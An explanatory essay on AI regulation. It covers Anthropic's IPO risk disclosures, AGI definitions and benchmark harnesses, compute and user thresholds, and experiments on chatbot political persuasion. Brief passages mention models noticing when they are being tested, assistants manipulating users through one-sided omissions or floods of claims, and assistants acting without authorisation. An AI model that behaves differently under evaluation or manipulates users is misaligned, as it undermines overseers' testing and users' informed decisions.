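A company that has itself described a danger is in an awkward position to object to regulation, as companies often do, on the ground that nobody has shown any. When Anthropic filed to sell shares on 26 October 2026, it devoted 93 of the document's 335 pages to risk factors, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported. One was that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". In the draft that Hindustan Times described, Anthropic also conceded that it faces "a significant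 limitation on our ability to assess model safety" because models may notice when someone is testing them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

These words carry more legal risk than a speech does, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. Before the filing, The State of AI had argued that existential risk was an "unusually cheap" subject for Anthropic to discuss, and that this would change once the company's officers and directors had to sign a document for the US securities regulator.

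The threat of a lawsuit, though, gives companies a reason to overstate the risks they face. An investor who loses money will find it harder to claim deception if the company listed the danger in advance, so lawyers tend to list everything. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic also chose its words carefully. Boston 25 News reported that it "discussed concerns" about existential risk, but thezvi complains that it did so only briefly and in the passive voice, while playing down the danger. The filing is therefore a less complete admission than the headlines suggested, and Hubinger's post was much blunter. Anthropic's filing can't yet be compared with OpenAI's, because OpenAI's draft is still confidential, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*.

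Even a full admission would answer only the objection that there is no danger to regulate. Anthropic could agree that its models might escape control and still object that a particular rule was useless, cost too much or spared its competitors. One company also can't make admissions on behalf of others. Safeguards would burden Mistral, users, and small firms that build on other companies' models, and none of them conceded anything when Amodei spoke.

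A developer's stated aim of building AGI can weaken its objections to safeguards, but Altman and Amodei may have few objections to safeguards in general, since both have asked governments for them. The stated aim would matter more if one of them later opposed the kind of rule he had once requested.

### Two developers with the same product

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, sell identical assistants, with the same models, filters and standing instructions. Each assistant has 50 million users. Alder says it is trying to build AGI. Birch says it has no such ambition and will keep improving its assistant for as long as people pay for it. Should the law require more of Alder?

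There seems to be little reason to treat the two companies' assistants differently. If both give the same bad medical advice, Alder's users are harmed no more than Birch's. A test for manipulation would produce the same result for both products, and a duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine would protect both groups equally well. Under the influence-based argument, the two companies therefore have the same duties.

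Alder's training runs could justify an inspection if its assistant is part of a larger project, as a defender of the aim-based argument might reply. On this view, subscriptions pay for Alder's research, conversations with users may help it train the next model, and that model may be far more dangerous than this one. But the reason for the inspection would be the training runs, not the stated aim. Birch should face the same inspection if it turned out to be doing the same research with the same money, whatever it had said about its ambitions. If Alder had no research staff and no computing power beyond what its assistant needed, there would be no training runs to inspect, despite its announcement.

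A developer's stated aim is a poor test of whether a rule should cover it. The test would cover companies that boast about their ambitions and miss those that keep quiet, so companies could choose whether the rule applied to them. A test based on conduct, such as the amount of computing power a company uses in training or the measured abilities of its models, would cover both kinds of company.

Alder's announcement may still justify treating it differently at the start of an investigation. A regulator with twenty inspectors can't visit every company at once, and it would be reasonable to begin with the one that says it is building AGI. The regulator could also ask Alder how it intends to keep such a system under control, which would be an odd question for a company that really was only improving an assistant. But the duties that Alder and Birch owe after the investigation should depend on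 what the inspectors find.

### The incentive to stay silent

If declaring an aim brought extra duties, developers could avoid them by describing the same plans in different terms. Companies already differ in the terms they use.

A penalty on declared aims would deprive everyone else of a free source of information. In the worked example, outsiders learned something from the statement and more from its absence, because firms that would succeed were more likely to make one. Suppose the penalty cuts the probability of a statement to 0.1 for every firm, whether or not it would succeed. The outsiders' estimate then stays at 20% whether a firm speaks or not. Companies might also become more guarded about danger, since a warning about AGI invites the question of who is building it.

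Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico, says that Anthropic warned investors that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions that affect its staff. Those are penalties for taking a political position, not for aiming at AGI, and Anthropic has continued to take positions. The report is still some evidence that companies consider how their public statements could hurt them.

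Complete silence would have drawbacks too. A company can hardly recruit hundreds of researchers to build AGI, or ask investors for tens of billions of dollars, without telling them its aim. But it could tell them privately and use a blander phrase in public. The objection is therefore strongest against rules that depend on particular words in public statements.

Governments could avoid the problem by requiring every company above a certain size to describe its plans, so that keeping quiet would break the rule. Securities law does something similar for companies that sell shares to the public. SmartAsset notes that a company's registration statement must become public at least 15 days before the company starts presenting the offering to investors. This rule doesn't apply to companies that stay private, and OpenAI has said it won't go public before 2027. A general duty to disclose plans would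 also need penalties for false answers and someone with enough access to detect them.

### Purpose in weapons treaties

International law sometimes takes purpose into account. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, toxic chemicals and their ingredients count as weapons unless a state intends them for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Chlorine shows why the drafters needed this definition, since armies used it as a weapon in the First World War and waterworks use it to make water safe to drink. If the treaty had simply listed banned chemicals, including chlorine would have stopped waterworks from using it, and omitting it would have let armies use it as a weapon.

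The Biological Weapons Convention similarly lets states keep germs and toxins for protective or other peaceful purposes, such as developing vaccines. ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* explains that the ban applies only to types and quantities without such a justification. An encyclopaedia article, *Biological Weapons Convention*, points out that this approach blurs the line between defensive and offensive research, because a laboratory working on protection against a weapon may need to study the same germs as one trying to make it. The United States once argued that the ban on equipment covers items whose design shows that they could have no use other than the forbidden one, or whose makers intended them to be capable of that use. The ICRC comments that few items would meet those criteria.

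Both conventions support the modest claim that states can agree on a rule that depends partly on purpose, even when a technology has good and bad uses. They also suggest how to check a stated purpose. A state that says its chlorine is for drinking water has to explain the excess if it holds a hundred times more than its waterworks need. Similarly, a government might ask whether a developer's computing power is consistent with its declared business of selling an assistant. The answer would be less clear than with chlorine, because demand for AI is growing so quickly that a very large order for chips could be entirely commercial.

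The comparison also fails in a more basic way. Under the weapons conventions, states declare peaceful purposes as a defence, and others look for signs that they are lying. In the aim-based argument, a developer's declared purpose counts against it, even though that purpose is to benefit humanity. States have agreed that poisoning people is a forbidden purpose, but not that building AGI is one. Until they do, a definition modelled on these treaties would have nothing to forbid.

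Nuclear safeguards rely much less on declared purpose. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors measure it and compare it with the records to see whether any is missing. Under the agency's standard agreement with these states, the inspectors' task is to detect in good time whether a state has diverted a significant quantity to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so they don't have to prove what the state meant to do with the missing material.

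This is the better model for anyone who doubts what developers say about their aims. An inspector who counts chips or measures training runs can treat Alder and Birch alike, and neither company gains anything by describing its aims differently. But AI is harder to count than plutonium, because a thief can copy a model's parameters and leave the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. Chips are closer to nuclear material, since they are physical objects that a few companies make. But the same chips can train a new model one day and answer customers' questions the next, so an inspector would need to know what they were computing as well as how many there were.

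## Whether AGI is defined well enough to trigger a rule

A rule that took effect when a company built AGI would need a test that the company, a regulator and a court could each apply to the same model and get the same answer. An inspector can count chips because people agree about what a chip is, but there is no such agreement about AGI.

### What each definition would measure

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. To apply this definition, a regulator would have to list the work that counts and decide whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages. If plumbing and nursing count, a model that only handles text and images may never qualify. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what is economically valuable depends on labour markets, wages and regulation, among other things. A change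 in wages could therefore change whether a model counts as AGI.

Some tests are meant to measure valuable work. VentureBeat describes one by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The test is based on GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations that OpenAI assembled, and ranks models by blind comparison of the documents, slides and spreadsheets they produce. It shows whether a model can produce a piece of work on request, which is only part of doing a job.

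OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans". Johnson replied by asking which humans, and smarter at what. Researchers at Google DeepMind had answered the first question in 2023 with a scheme called "Levels of AGI", which runs from level 0, no AI, to level 5, which outperforms everyone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scheme's table, in which level 4 requires a system to perform at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo had each reached that level in a single game, but no general system had. A legislature could write one of these levels into law, but it would still have to choose the tasks. Google researchers were still working on that in May 2026. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), they proposed a list of the human mental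 abilities that an AGI should match, and wrote that the lack of good measurements makes it harder for policymakers to govern AI well.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) went further by scoring AI systems against its definition. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its tests are adapted from those psychologists use on people and cover ten areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, memory, vision and speed. Each area is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% is AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, which includes recalling what a user discussed with it the day before. In August 2026 the project's web page still gave scores only for those two models.

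This is the most usable of the definitions for a regulator, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead. A system could score 90% overall and still have no long-term memory, which would be a kind of amnesia. They also acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable. GPT-5's score would rise to 66% if general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double, and fall to 50% if the three memory areas counted double instead. A rule that began at 60% would therefore cover GPT-5 under the first weighting but not the second.

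### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that others could decide for themselves whether AGI had arrived, but added, "I think we're there" (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). He ended the briefing by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

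Brockman's best evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games to learn how many moves people need, and it reports that humans can solve all of them.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for Astra because ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls, for example, what the model can remember between turns. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. Astra's best score there was 62.7%, at a cost of about $26,000. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve hidden reasoning between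 turns and compress long conversations. Astra's best score there was 99.9%, at a cost of about $19,000.

There is a good case for each harness. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between developers, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games using that harness. But customers can use OpenAI's extra features, so the higher score may be closer to what they get. OpenAI made this argument in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that ARC Prize had tested in the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still a very large improvement.

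If a law had defined AGI as any model that scored 90% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have qualified in one harness but not in the other on the day of its release. The law could name an official harness, but a developer might then sell a model that fell short in that harness and did far better in the one its customers used. Applying the law to whole systems rather than models would avoid this problem, but an outside company could then turn another developer's model into "AGI" without that developer's knowledge. The Next Web reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

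ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it had warned when it launched the test that even a perfect score would not prove a system had this ability. Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, but the test consists of games with fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what people do. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies OpenAI with chips, however, declared that AGI had arrived.

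The Charter's definition doesn't settle the matter either. The Next Web reports that in Artificial Analysis's tests, Astra did better than its predecessor on long professional tasks. It reportedly did worse, by about the same amount, on a benchmark that weights tasks by their economic importance.

OpenAI's published figures also kept changing. Fortune (2026) found that the draft announcement gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 and the live version 99.99%. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% for Astra at its maximum reasoning setting and 99.9% two settings lower, so OpenAI may only have swapped one run for another. But Astra's reported rate of false statements went from 4.2% to 2% within hours, and later back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Fortune that adjustments before publication are normal. They may be, but if legal duties depended on such a score, someone other than the developer would have to set the method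 in advance and record the result.

### When money depended on the word

Microsoft and OpenAI once had more reason than any legislature to define AGI, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on the definition. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording over seven years. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The definition in OpenAI's Charter was too loose for a contract. According to documents that *The Information* described in December 2024, the two companies agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

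A profit figure is easier to check than general intelligence, but it measures commercial success. Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. A profit test might count a very popular shopping assistant as AGI and miss a highly capable research system with no obvious customers.

OpenAI and Microsoft also had opposite interests in whether AGI was declared, since a declaration would free OpenAI from obligations and end Microsoft's rights. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

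Six months later they dropped the idea. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder reported the same. Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* relays a report of the cap's size that Reuters could not verify.

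The parties relied first on the word "AGI", then on a profit figure, then on a panel, and finally on dates and a sum of money. This suggests they could not find a test for AGI that both would trust with so much at stake. But the new terms had other attractions, such as letting OpenAI sell through any cloud provider, so the vagueness of AGI may not have been the main reason for the change.

When a reporter asked in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Six months earlier, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel and put some of Microsoft's rights at stake. By September, a declaration had no such consequences. A safety rule that took effect once AGI was reached would give a developer reason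 to insist that AGI was still some years off.

### Using a proxy instead

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) identifies six obstacles to choosing good research goals and argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse. It recommends that researchers pursue many specific scientific, engineering and social goals instead. Vagueness is a more serious defect in a law than in a research programme, because researchers can do useful work while they disagree about their goal, but a company has to know before it acts whether a legal duty applies to it.

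A rule triggered by AGI might also take effect too late. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from AI that could engineer a pandemic or attack a power grid, and expect that some such systems could arrive before AGI. Such a system could have severe gaps in other abilities, such as memory or vision, and score well under 100%.

Laws often avoid defining a difficult concept by measuring something else. Police enforce drink-driving laws by measuring the alcohol in a driver's breath, so they don't need to define drunkenness. The limit is worth having even though some drivers are dangerous below it and others are safe above it. A legislature worried about AGI could likewise choose a proxy, something measurable that tends to accompany the danger.

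This reply seems right, but it doesn't help the aim-based argument much. Evidence about crashes justifies an alcohol limit, not the meaning of "drunk". A threshold for AI would similarly need evidence that models above it are more dangerous, and once a legislature had that evidence, neither the rule nor its justification would need to mention AGI.

### Computing power, ability and size

The most established proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models have extra duties to test them and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Axios reports that OpenAI trained Astra on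 more than 100,000 chips. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, a plausible figure for recent hardware, the training run would pass the European threshold in about 28 hours and the Californian one in under 12 days.

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but compute only loosely predicts ability. As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability, so a fixed compute threshold gradually misses more of the models it was meant to cover. It also misses gains made after training, such as Astra's 37 percentage points from the change of harness. The AI Act partly allows for this. Developers can argue that a model above the threshold is not a systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate models below it as systemic risks on other grounds, including how many people use them.

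Capability thresholds track the danger more directly. OpenAI's safety framework has a "critical" level for cybersecurity, which The Next Web describes as the ability to find and build working attacks on well-defended systems, using previously unknown flaws, without human help. Astra was the first of the company's models to reach that level, and OpenAI slowed its release and blocked public access to its most advanced cyber abilities without having to decide whether it was AGI.

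The main weakness of capability thresholds is measurement. The choice of harness can move a score across a threshold, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. OpenAI itself classified Astra, whereas under the US government's order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified set of tests. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train models for the tests, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the decision, and developers' participation is voluntary. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model, but only if there is already cause for suspicion, either because the developer's documentation is inadequate or because the Commission's scientific panel has raised an alert.

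A rule can also apply to a company rather than to a particular model. SB 53 does this in part by reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. This spares small firms, and regulators don't have to classify every new model. But revenue is a poor guide to danger when a company is funded by investors. Spending on AI research would be a better guide, although companies would dispute which spending counts. The rule could also depend on the number of users. The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, and a similar threshold for AI products would follow from the influence-based argument.

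### Four developers

Four invented developers show how much depends on the choice of trigger.

- A firm of twelve people says it is building AGI. It has trained one small model, using 10^22 operations, and has a few thousand users.
- A giant technology company says only that it makes useful products. It has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations that can find unknown flaws in well-defended software, and it has 500 million users.
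- A companion app, which offers conversation and friendship, has 100 million users. Its model took 10^24 operations and has no dangerous technical abilities. Its revenue is $300 million a year.
- A laboratory says that it is seeking superintelligence. It has no product, users or revenue, but it spends $3 billion a year on research and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

In the table, "yes" means that the developer meets the condition. For simplicity, the users are all in the place that makes the rule.

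| Trigger | Small firm | Giant | Companion app | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says it is trying to build AGI | Yes | No | No | Yes, if superintelligence counts |
| Has built AGI | No | Disputed | No | Unknown |
| More than 10^25 training operations | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| More than 10^26 training operations | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model has a dangerous technical ability | No | Yes | No | Unknown until someone tests it |
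| Revenue above $500 million | No | Yes | No | No |
| Research spending above $1 billion | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| More than 45 million users | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A rule triggered by the stated aim of building AGI would cover the small firm, which on these facts can do the least harm, and miss both developers with a significant number of users. A rule triggered when someone built AGI would first lead to a dispute over whether the giant had done so, and might never apply to the others.

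Thresholds based on compute or research spending would cover the giant and the laboratory but not the companion app, which may influence its users more than many better models influence theirs. Only a threshold based on the number of users would cover the app. The laboratory's revenue is too low to meet SB 53's revenue threshold, so it would escape the law's heaviest duties despite passing the compute threshold. Even passing a threshold may not be enough, since some duties begin only when a company puts a model on the market, which the laboratory has not done.

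A rule could combine triggers, for instance by covering any developer that passes either 10^25 operations or 45 million users. That would include the giant, the app and the laboratory, but not the small firm. Their duties could then differ. It would make sense to test the app for manipulation and the laboratory's model for help with weapons, while the giant would need both tests.

Such a rule does not need the word AGI, but it could still miss the small firm. If the firm's twelve people found a way to do with 10^22 operations what others need 10^26 to do, they would stay below every threshold based on size. Only testing would reveal the model's abilities, and, as with Alder, the firm's announcement would be a reason to test it early.

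## How far deployed systems influence decisions

A rule triggered by the number of users would cover the companion app that every other threshold missed. Such a rule makes sense only if a product with many users also changes what those people decide, which premise 3 asserts. The number of users is easier to check than whether the product changes their decisions. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, according to a figure cited in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the number of messages in its title. But many of those messages have little effect on anything. A chatbot's advice on how long to boil an egg influences a decision, but one too minor to need a treaty.

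### Persuasion, reliance and delegation

An AI system can influence a decision through persuasion, reliance or delegation. Suppose Nadia is choosing a pension fund. She is persuaded if one fund's chatbot argues for that fund, answers her objections and changes her mind. She relies on an assistant if she has no opinion yet, asks the one she uses every day which fund suits someone her age, and picks the fund it names because its advice has been good before. She delegates if she gives the assistant access to her account and lets it decide where to move her savings.

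A chatbot can persuade a user only if the user pays attention to its arguments. A user who relies on an assistant's advice only has to trust it, and one who delegates a decision only has to give it permission, so either may not notice a bad choice for years. An assistant might also do things the user never authorised, which is a separate problem. Most of the experiments concern persuasion, because researchers can measure an opinion before and after a conversation, but most everyday use looks more like reliance.

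### Where influence becomes manipulation

If an investment fund's chatbot gives a customer correct figures about fees and returns, it is persuading her by giving reasons. It is manipulating her if it invents a deadline, which deceives her, or if it keeps her talking until two in the morning and then asks her to sign, which bypasses her judgement.

It is harder to say whether an assistant that is truthful but one-sided is persuading or manipulating. Suppose it tells Nadia ten true things in favour of a fund and leaves out that the fees double after two years. If it is the fund's own chatbot, she expects a sales pitch and can look for the other side elsewhere. But if it presents itself as impartial, it invites her to assume that it has mentioned whatever matters most, and leaving out the fees then gives her a false belief, just as a lie would. So the same ten statements could be manipulation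 when they come from an assistant that claims to be impartial, even if they would only be persuasion from the fund.

Every answer leaves something out, and a 200-word answer about pensions has to omit nearly everything, but omissions can have different explanations. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the answer would still influence Nadia if she knew the reason for the omission. She would hardly mind learning that it was short to save her time, but she would mind learning that it left out the fees because the fund had paid the developer.

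This test works less well when nobody chose the omission. A model might favour certain funds because of an accident in its training, without its developer knowing. "Manipulation" seems a strange word for this, because nobody is trying to do anything to Nadia, yet she is just as badly informed. Testing what the model actually recommends could find such a case, which rules that depend on the developer's intentions would miss.

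### Experiments on political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), also published in *Science*, is the largest study of persuasion by chatbots. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement, talked to one of 19 AI models instructed to change their minds, and then rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

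A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than how its developer had refined it. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers took to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared, added less than half a point. The researchers also wrote a program to choose the most persuasive of at least twelve draft replies from a small open-weight model, which raised the model's effect from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.

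Professional fact-checkers and AI tools rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. However, the more persuasive models and instructions tended to produce more false claims. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under other instructions, but only 62% of the time when told to use information. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling a model to make things up did not increase its effect. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Models may make more false claims because they run out of accurate ones when they produce 25 claims in a short conversation.

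If false claims persuade no better than true ones, a law that stopped AI systems from making any false claims would reduce manipulation but leave the systems almost as persuasive.

### Experiments on voters

Votes are usually harder to change than opinions about policies, so *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for candidates in real elections. The American experiment involved 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 presidential election (Scimex, *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*). Each talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the study, reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. It puts the realistic effect of political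 advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

A three-point shift on a scale of support does not mean that three in a hundred people changed their vote. Lin and colleagues also asked how participants would vote if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after conversations with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 after conversations with the pro-Trump one. The effects were larger before Canada's 2025 election. The pro-Carney chatbot raised Mark Carney's share by 5 points, and the pro-Poilievre chatbot raised Pierre Poilievre's by 7.2, but by only 2.5 when it was told to avoid facts and evidence. In Poland, each leading candidate's share was between 6 and 9.5 points higher among people who had talked to the chatbot supporting him than among those who had talked to the one supporting his rival. That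 difference combines the effects of both chatbots, so it overstates the effect of either one alone.

Rand told Scientific American that the results contradict the common view that it is extremely difficult to change people's minds about politics. That seems right at least for the few minutes after a conversation, but it is less clear whether the change lasts. Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later and estimated that a little over a third of the effect remained, based on how closely each person's later change matched the immediate one. When they instead compared people who had talked to the Harris chatbot with people who had talked to the Trump chatbot, most of the remaining differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The exception was the intention to vote for Harris. The researchers explain that the follow-up had too few participants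 to detect small effects reliably, which is fair, but the size of the lasting effect remains uncertain.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people to test whether AI models are more persuasive than humans. Participants talked by text message with either an AI model or a human who was trying to change their mind about a British policy issue. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

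| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, reread their old conversations and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. The debaters had needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

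The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say, which creates another hard case for the definition of manipulation. Making thirty-seven claims looks like persuasion, because each claim is an apparent reason. But nobody can check that many in a quarter of an hour, and participants' sense that their partner had lied to them was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to think of objections. If so, some of the effect may come from overwhelming people's judgement, even when every claim is true.

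In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with a conversation on another subject. Talking to a canvasser from a firm that had previously fundraised for the charity increased the average by less than 7 pence. So the AI could change what people did with money as well as what they said, though the sums were small and came from a bonus they had only just received.

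Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

### Reasons to expect less outside experiments

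The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and received payment. In the 2026 study, a typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few people are likely to spend that long arguing with a campaign's chatbot about immigration, and those who would are probably unusual. In their 2025 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the most important limit on AI persuasion may be the difficulty of getting people to have the long, detailed conversations that work best.

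Participants in the voter experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which makes the results harder to apply to ordinary conversations. Knowing this may have put them on their guard, so a covert attempt could work better. But they may also have paid closer attention than they would at home, which could have made the AI more persuasive.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues also found little or no advantage from tailoring, but they found that talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a short text written by one. Their very large sample gives their result on conversation more weight. Both studies count against the popular fear that AI will sway voters by exploiting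 each person's particular weaknesses.

Chatbots' influence also depends on the cost of reaching people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) uses simulations to estimate that campaigns would spend between $48 and $74 for each voter they persuaded with a chatbot, compared with $100 using traditional methods. Persuading 75,000 voters would therefore cost between $3.6 million and about $5.6 million, instead of $7.5 million. That saving would help a campaign but would not transform politics. The paper concludes that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat of this kind, but warns that this could change as models improve and it becomes easier to get voters to talk to them.

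That estimate is for campaigns that have to find an audience, which the developer of a popular assistant already has. If its model began to favour a party, the developer would pay nothing extra to reach users, although the model would influence only those who raised the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) make the related point that even if every campaign could use the best AI, its suppliers would gain power because they could decide which positions their models would argue for.

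### An estimate for one election

Suppose a country has 50 million voters and 10% of them have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot about an election. If 3% of those 5 million people change their intended vote, that makes 150,000 changes. If half of the changes last until polling day, the conversations change roughly 75,000 votes.

That figure holds only if all the chatbots push voters towards the same candidate. If 45,000 of the lasting changes favoured one candidate and 30,000 the other, the net effect would be 15,000 votes, a fifth of the total.

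The table shows what happens under other assumptions. In each row the net push is still a fifth.

| Voters exposed | Exposed voters who change their vote | Changes that last | Changed votes if all push one way | Net changed votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 50% | 75,000 | 15,000 |
| 10% | 3% | 33% | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 3% | 14% | 21,000 | 4,200 |
| 1% | 3% | 50% | 7,500 | 1,500 |
| 10% | 7% | 50% | 175,000 | 35,000 |

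The second row uses roughly the persistence Lin and colleagues estimated after a month. The third uses what remained of the AI's effect on policy opinions after five to ten months in the 2026 study. The last uses the best result in Canada. Persistence matters less if the conversation happens the day before the vote, and it may matter less if a voter hears the same case from the same assistant every week.

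In a race between two candidates, each voter who switches changes the margin by two votes. A net 15,000 switches would therefore change it by 30,000, or 0.06% of 50 million, which is enough to decide only a very close election. Poland's 2025 presidential run-off was quite close, with a margin of about 370,000 among nearly 21 million votes. At the rates in the first row, the margin there would have changed by about 62,000 if all chatbots had favoured the same candidate.

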